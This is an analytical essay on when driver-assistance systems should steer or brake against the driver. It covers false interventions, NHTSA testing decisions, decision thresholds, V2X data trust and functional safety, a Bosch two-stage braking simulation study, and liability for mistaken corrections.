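Software has trouble recognising when a driver has a good reason to leave her lane, such as swerving around a ladder or a child. In 2024 NHTSA decided against a false-positive test for lane keeping because it could not yet define a repeatable boundary between deliberate steering without a signal and drifting. It planned research on when such systems should not intervene, for example when a pedestrian or cyclist is partly in the car's lane. Steering force, steering speed and gaze direction might help reveal the driver's intention.

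A deliberate swerve is not always the safer choice, however. A driver who swerves to miss a ladder may hit a motorcyclist she hasn't seen. Even if the car knows that she intends to leave the lane, it can't infer from this whether she knows about the motorcyclist.

The same problem arises with the turn signal. The carmaker Rivian told NHTSA that signalling should affect only the warning, and the agency agreed that a blind spot system should intervene whether or not the driver signals. This protects drivers who signal without looking, but the car will sometimes oppose a driver who has looked and judged the gap correctly.

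There is little direct evidence that false interventions cause harm, but regulators and companies take the risk seriously. The US consumer group Center for Auto Safety and the sensor maker Vayyar warned NHTSA that a false activation could make the driver react dangerously. The agency agreed and added that false activations could also lead drivers to turn the system off.

Carmakers disagreed about how to test for false interventions. Toyota argued that a few runs could not show whether a system was robust. Tesla argued that designers who reduce false interventions may also increase missed ones, and that reducing missed ones would save more lives. NHTSA kept its false-positive test as a minimum standard and said it would watch for complaints about frequent false activations, which it can investigate as a safety defect.

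The worry about reliance comes mainly from systems that steer continuously. *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura of the steering-system maker JTEKT, describes the paradox that more reliable automation gives a driver less reason to stay attentive. A lane-centring system steers for the whole journey, so the driver soon learns that she can relax. Blind spot intervention may not act for years, so she has little chance to learn to depend on it. The mirror lamp lights up on most trips and seems more likely to replace a glance over the shoulder.

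Evidence on whether drivers turn these systems off is mixed. NHTSA cites studies in which drivers frequently turned off lane departure systems. But research the IIHS submitted to the agency found that drivers were more likely to use lane keeping than lane departure warning. They also used systems more when the steering came early and often than when it came late and rarely. So drivers don't seem to object to steering itself, though they might object to steering that is often wrong. To earn credit in NHTSA's programme, blind spot systems must switch themselves back on each time the car starts.

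### When intervention is worth the risk

Both cases leave the same trade-off between crashes prevented and harm from false interventions. Let q be the probability that a crash will happen if the car does nothing, and r the share of such crashes that a warning alone would prevent. H is the average harm from a crash and F the average harm from a false intervention. If an intervention always prevents the crash, the car should intervene when:

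- q(1 − r)H > (1 − q)F

The left side is the expected harm that steering would prevent beyond what a warning already prevents. The right side is the expected harm from steering when no crash was coming. Solving for q gives the threshold:

- q > F / [F + (1 − r)H]

The table shows how certain the car would need to be. The values are illustrative because nobody has measured F, but the first column uses the 14 percent from the crash records.

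| Harm of a false intervention compared with a crash (F/H) | Warning prevents 14% | Warning prevents 50% | Warning prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 50% | 83% |

The more crashes a warning prevents, the fewer are left for automatic steering to prevent, so the car needs stronger evidence before it overrides the driver. A warning may work well for a driver who has just signalled and is watching the mirror, but hardly at all for one who is asleep. A car that monitors its driver could therefore act on weaker evidence when the driver is not paying attention.

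If steering prevents only half of the crashes that a warning would not, the benefit halves. With F/H at 0.1 and r at 50 percent, the threshold rises from 17 to 29 percent.

The harm of a crash depends on who is in the other lane. NHTSA counted about 5,100 lane-change crashes a year between a vehicle and a motorcycle, 106 of them fatal. That is about 21 fatal crashes per 1,000, compared with about one death per 1,000 lane-change crashes overall. If the harm were 20 times greater, a 17 percent threshold for intervening would fall to about 1 percent. This favours intervening on much weaker evidence when the other vehicle may be a motorcycle. However, NHTSA's intervention tests use only a dummy car.

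### How often a good detector would be wrong

As with warnings, even an accurate system can make many false interventions. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 lane change in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that it will end in a crash unless somebody reacts. The system detects 90 percent of these and intervenes wrongly in 0.01 percent of safe lane changes. In a million lane changes:

- 100 are dangerous, and the system intervenes correctly in 90;
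- 999,900 are safe, and the system intervenes wrongly in about 100.

When the system is triggered, the probability of danger is 90/190, or 47 percent, so about half of the interventions are false. If a warning would prevent half of crashes, the threshold for overriding the driver is 17 percent, and the rule favours overriding. If a warning would prevent 90 percent of crashes, the threshold is 50 percent, and the rule narrowly favours a warning. If the false-trigger rate were 0.1 percent instead, only 8 percent of interventions would be correct, and the rule would favour a warning in both cases.

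The example overstates the benefit of intervening, because drivers notice and correct most of their own mistakes. Americans have about one police-reported lane-change crash for every 6 million miles they drive. If they change lanes once every three miles, that is one crash in 2 million lane changes. With the same 90 percent detection rate and 0.01 percent false-trigger rate, the system would intervene falsely more than 200 times for each crash it could prevent.

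To reach the 17 percent threshold at that crash rate, the system could intervene wrongly only about once in 440,000 safe lane changes. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a carmaker would need about 1.3 million safe lane changes with no false interventions, or roughly 4 million miles of driving. NHTSA's four false-positive runs cannot show this, but a carmaker could collect the evidence by running the software in customers' cars without letting it steer.

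### Functional safety and data from other cars

A driver may be able to overcome one false correction, but a fault that makes the car steer repeatedly, or at full strength, is more serious. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, the discipline of keeping the risk from faults in electronic systems acceptably low.

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazardous events that a fault could cause and give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. As *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021) explains, the level depends on how severe the damage could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily people could keep control. Limiting a system's steering force makes it easier for people to keep control, so it can lower the level the system needs. Parts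 that contribute to a safety function have to meet that function's requirements.

This is harder when one of the "parts" is another car. A van might leave out a doubtful detection because it doesn't affect the van's own driving. A car changing lanes might then treat the space as empty. The combination could be dangerous even if each vehicle's software met its own safety requirements. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* points out that engineers can identify some safety goals only by analysing the cooperating vehicles together.

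The first radio functions only informed the driver. According to *C-ITS Deployment in Europe* (2016), such functions did not need a rigorous functional safety assessment, but direct control of the vehicle would bring new requirements.

The industry had not met those requirements by 2025. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) describes what a receiving car would need to know before using another car's data in a safety-rated function:

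- **Sensor abilities:** A radar built for adaptive cruise control measures distance and speed ahead well, but may measure sideways speed poorly. Its data may be unsuitable for judging a lane change.
- **Operating conditions:** A camera that is reliable in daylight may not be reliable at night or in fog.
- **Completeness:** The receiver has to distinguish an area the sender found empty from one it could not observe.
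- **Intended use:** If the sender would brake or steer on its own data, it has probably applied stricter quality checks than if it would only display them.
- **Current health:** The receiver needs to know if the sender's equipment has detected a fault.

Current messages include position uncertainty and the areas the sensors can observe. But 5GAA notes that neither status messages nor collective perception messages include the results of error monitoring or the health of the components that produced the data.

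Position accuracy is another difficulty. For its example functions, 5GAA assumes that each vehicle's position is accurate to within 1.5 metres under an open sky. If two cars' positions are off by that much in opposite directions, the estimated distance between them could be wrong by 3 metres, enough to place one of them in the wrong lane.

Sending all the missing information with every message would use too much data, and could expose trade secrets and make vehicles easier to identify. 5GAA therefore suggests that an approval authority check a vehicle's sensors and software before the model goes on sale, and issue a certificate stating how far other vehicles can trust its data. The sender would transmit the certificate when two vehicles first make contact, then report only changes, such as a new fault. Carmakers and governments would first have to agree on common rules.

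Others would give the radio its own safety rating. *S2V2X* proposes treating V2X as one more sensor, with its own safety targets. Autotalks' *Functional Safety for V2X use cases* (2021) recommends ASIL B for avoiding false alarms and ASIL A for keeping the link available. Autotalks makes V2X chips, so it stands to gain from a requirement for specialised ones. A safety-rated receiver makes errors in its own processing less likely, but it cannot correct false data from the sender.

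### Bosch's two-stage brake

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that full automatic emergency braking needs an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) rating, because braking hard by mistake can cause a crash. Standard status and collective perception messages carry no functional safety guarantees, so they cannot trigger full braking. The supplier Bosch has designed a system that works within these limits.

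The researchers propose braking in two stages. Radio data can trigger partial braking at 4 m/s², which they assume needs no ASIL rating. Full braking, at 9 m/s², starts only when the car's own sensors detect the danger.

The partial brake activates when all of these conditions are true:

- the car has received messages from the other vehicle;
- it predicts that its front will hit that vehicle;
- the predicted crash is less than a set time away, between 1.25 and 2 seconds in different tests;
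- the car can only just stop in time by braking at 4 m/s²;
- the driver is not accelerating by more than 1 m/s².

Full braking has similar conditions, with a limit of 1.25 seconds. It also starts only once the driver can no longer steer around the other vehicle. This delay reduces false activations but leaves less time to stop. The driver can override the system's decision, for example by braking harder.

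The time limit matters because gentle braking has to start earlier. A car travelling at speed v covers v × T in T seconds and needs v²/2b to stop at a braking rate b. Ignoring the brake's response delay, the highest speed from which it can stop is:

- v = 2bT

Braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop from 58 km/h with a limit of 2 seconds, but from only 36 km/h with a limit of 1.25 seconds. Full braking can stop it from 81 km/h with the 1.25-second limit, if the road has enough grip.

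Zimmermann and colleagues tested the brakes in simulations of 925 real crashes from the German In-Depth Accident Study, which records injury crashes around Hannover and Dresden. In each crash, the front of a car hit the side of another car or a bicycle. The simulator replayed the recorded movements and road conditions, and changed the car's speed when a brake activated. The table shows the share of crashes avoided by a car with one radar and one camera.

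| Earliest start of the radio-triggered brake | Full braking from own sensors | Partial braking from radio data | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s before the crash | 36.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| 1.5 s | 36.4% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| 1.25 s | 36.4% | 41.0% | 75.5% |

With other sensor sets, full braking alone avoided 33.9 to 38.9 percent of the crashes, and the two stages together 75.2 to 88.4 percent.

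The gain is large, but revealing hidden vehicles accounts for less than half of it. Full braking failed mainly because of late detection in only 12.6 percent of the crashes. In another 27.7 percent, the road had too little grip for the planned braking, and in 14.5 percent the system waited too long because the driver could still have steered away. Partial braking avoids much of the last two problems because it needs less grip and starts earlier.

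When the researchers gave the full braking system the road's grip level and removed the wait, it avoided 62.3 percent of crashes. That closed about two-thirds of the gap with the radio-triggered brake at its 2-second setting. A car could also begin braking gently and early using only its own sensors, but the study did not test this, so it is unclear how much radio itself contributes.

The results are also optimistic because every vehicle had a radio and the simulation had no lost messages or position errors. The radio range was a realistic 56 metres, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before the car could use the data. The tests used only situations that had ended in a crash. They therefore provide evidence about the benefit of intervening, but not about how often the brake would activate when no crash was coming, and the decision rule depends on this false-trigger rate.

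None of the crashes happened during a lane change, when braking often helps less. If another vehicle is alongside, braking does not stop the car from moving sideways into it. If a vehicle is approaching from behind, braking brings it closer. Blind spot intervention therefore usually needs to steer. The assumption that braking at 4 m/s² needs no ASIL rating does not show how much steering would be acceptable.

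In 2024, the US regulator NHTSA left V2X out of its plans for new car safety ratings through 2033, citing uncertainty about the deployment of cellular V2X and the need to develop test procedures, including for cybersecurity. It also said that research was needed to determine the safety potential of V2X given other new technology, such as automatic braking at intersections. The Bosch results, published a year later, help assess that potential, but they come from simulations with perfect communication.

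### When only the radio reveals the hazard

Suppose a motorcycle pulls out from behind a van to overtake, and the driver ahead starts to move left. Her car's own sensors have not detected the motorcycle, but the car has received a radio report of it. The car could use the report in several ways, each with a different weakness.

| Design | What the car does with the report | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
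| Confirm with its own sensors | Searches for the motorcycle but does not steer | Any correction before the motorcycle comes into view |
| Prepare or warn | Warns the driver and gets its safety systems ready | Protection for a driver who misses or ignores the warning |
| Limit the force | Steers gently | Protection for a driver who pushes through |
| Escalate in stages | Warns, then resists, then steers harder if the evidence improves | Time, and a strong correction if the evidence does not improve |

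If the car waits for confirmation, the radio message can still save time. Autotalks gives the example of a system that normally needs 400 milliseconds to identify a danger but may need only 100 if a radio message indicates where to look. At a sideways speed of 0.7 m/s, a car moves about 20 centimetres in the 300 milliseconds saved.

A car can also use a report to prepare. According to Autotalks, a system whose receiver has no safety rating should not start braking, but it could warn the driver, build up brake pressure or tighten the seat belts. If the report is wrong, these actions do little harm. But brake pressure and seat belts do not keep the car in its lane, so the driver still has to respond to the warning.

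Limiting the steering force reduces the harm from a mistaken override, but a driver who has seen an empty lane in her mirror is likely to steer against that force, whether the shared sensor report is right or wrong.

Fuchs and colleagues propose a way to make resistance less abrupt. Many lane-centring systems switch off once the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel, which can confuse her. With shared control, the system keeps steering along with her. The software converts her effort on the wheel into a steering angle and adds it to the angle it had planned.

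In their lane-change function, the driver signals and then feels some resistance. Once she has moved the car about 0.2 metres off its path, the system plans a new path and guides her into the next lane. They argue that this would make blind spot intervention unnecessary, because a driver who has to start the lane change herself will presumably check the traffic.

Their experiment does not test that argument. Six drivers changed lanes at 50 km/h on a straight road, three times in each mode. The researchers measured steering effort (turning force multiplied by how fast the wheel turned), but a driver can turn the wheel firmly without looking. If she does so when the next lane is occupied, this design would help her into it. To protect against blind spots, the resistance would have to last as long as the lane is occupied.

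Escalating in stages makes the strength of the response depend on the strength of the evidence. The decision rule can set the boundaries. As an illustration, suppose a warning alone prevents half of all crashes, and the car can choose between two levels of steering:

| Response | Harm if false, compared with a crash | Share of the remaining crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Light resistance | 0.01 | 30% |
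| Full correction | 0.1 | 90% |

The car should only warn the driver when the probability of a crash is below about 6 percent. Above that, light resistance becomes worthwhile, and above about 23 percent, full correction becomes the better choice.

If a radio report puts the probability of danger at 10 percent, the car should resist the lane change lightly. If its radar then gives a signal nine times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the probability rises to 50 percent, which justifies a full correction. If the van keeps blocking the radar's view, the car keeps resisting lightly, which stops only some drivers. Stronger steering would then need better evidence from radio, such as agreement between several vehicles or a certified sender.

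There is time for separate stages only if the driver signals first. Otherwise, the warning and the resistance have to start almost together.

### Who controls the car and who answers for a mistake

Traffic law generally assumes the driver is in control. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which applies in most of Europe, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts systems that influence the driving if they comply with the United Nations' vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The US belongs to a 1949 convention that also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles.

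A correction that the driver can override, as UN Regulation No. 79 requires, fits these rules. But a legal right to override helps little if the driver has only half a second to understand what the car is doing. A carmaker could not reasonably rely on it as the only protection against false interventions.

Automated vehicles may give up more control than cars with human drivers. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a system in which automated vehicles send their planned paths to a roadside unit, which sends a safe path back to any vehicle it judges to be in danger. SAE's J3216 standard calls this prescriptive cooperation, and the receiving vehicle is expected to comply. An automated vehicle can follow the new path without a struggle over the wheel, but the same approach would be much riskier in an ordinary car because the driver may already be steering the other way.

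Liability is less settled. Suppose a van wrongly reports a car in the next lane, and the car receiving the report steers to avoid it and hits a barrier. The van's equipment produced the false report, but the receiving car's manufacturer designed it to steer in response to such reports. The driver could, in theory, have overridden the steering.

5GAA, an industry association, favours the design principle of keeping responsibility as close as possible to the vehicle that acts. It therefore prefers that senders transmit evidence about their data and let the receiver decide whether to use the data. It also warns that senders may refuse liability for this extra information. A court could divide responsibility differently, depending on national law and who could have prevented the error.

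Certification would make responsibility easier to assign. If the van's certification covered the faulty sensor, investigators could check whether the van met the certified standard. If the van was uncertified, the receiving car's manufacturer would have to explain why its car acted on the report. Investigators would also need records of the messages, what the receiving car's own sensors detected and how the driver responded. Because vehicles change their identifiers for privacy, tracing a message to the van might require help from the organisation that issued its digital certificates.

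Carmakers may also face more blame for acting wrongly than for failing to act. If the car ignores a correct but unconfirmed report of a motorcycle and the driver changes lanes and hits it, the manufacturer can argue that the system was only an aid. If the car steers into a barrier because of a false report, the manufacturer's software caused the movement. A manufacturer may therefore prefer to use radio data only for warnings, even when steering would prevent more harm overall.
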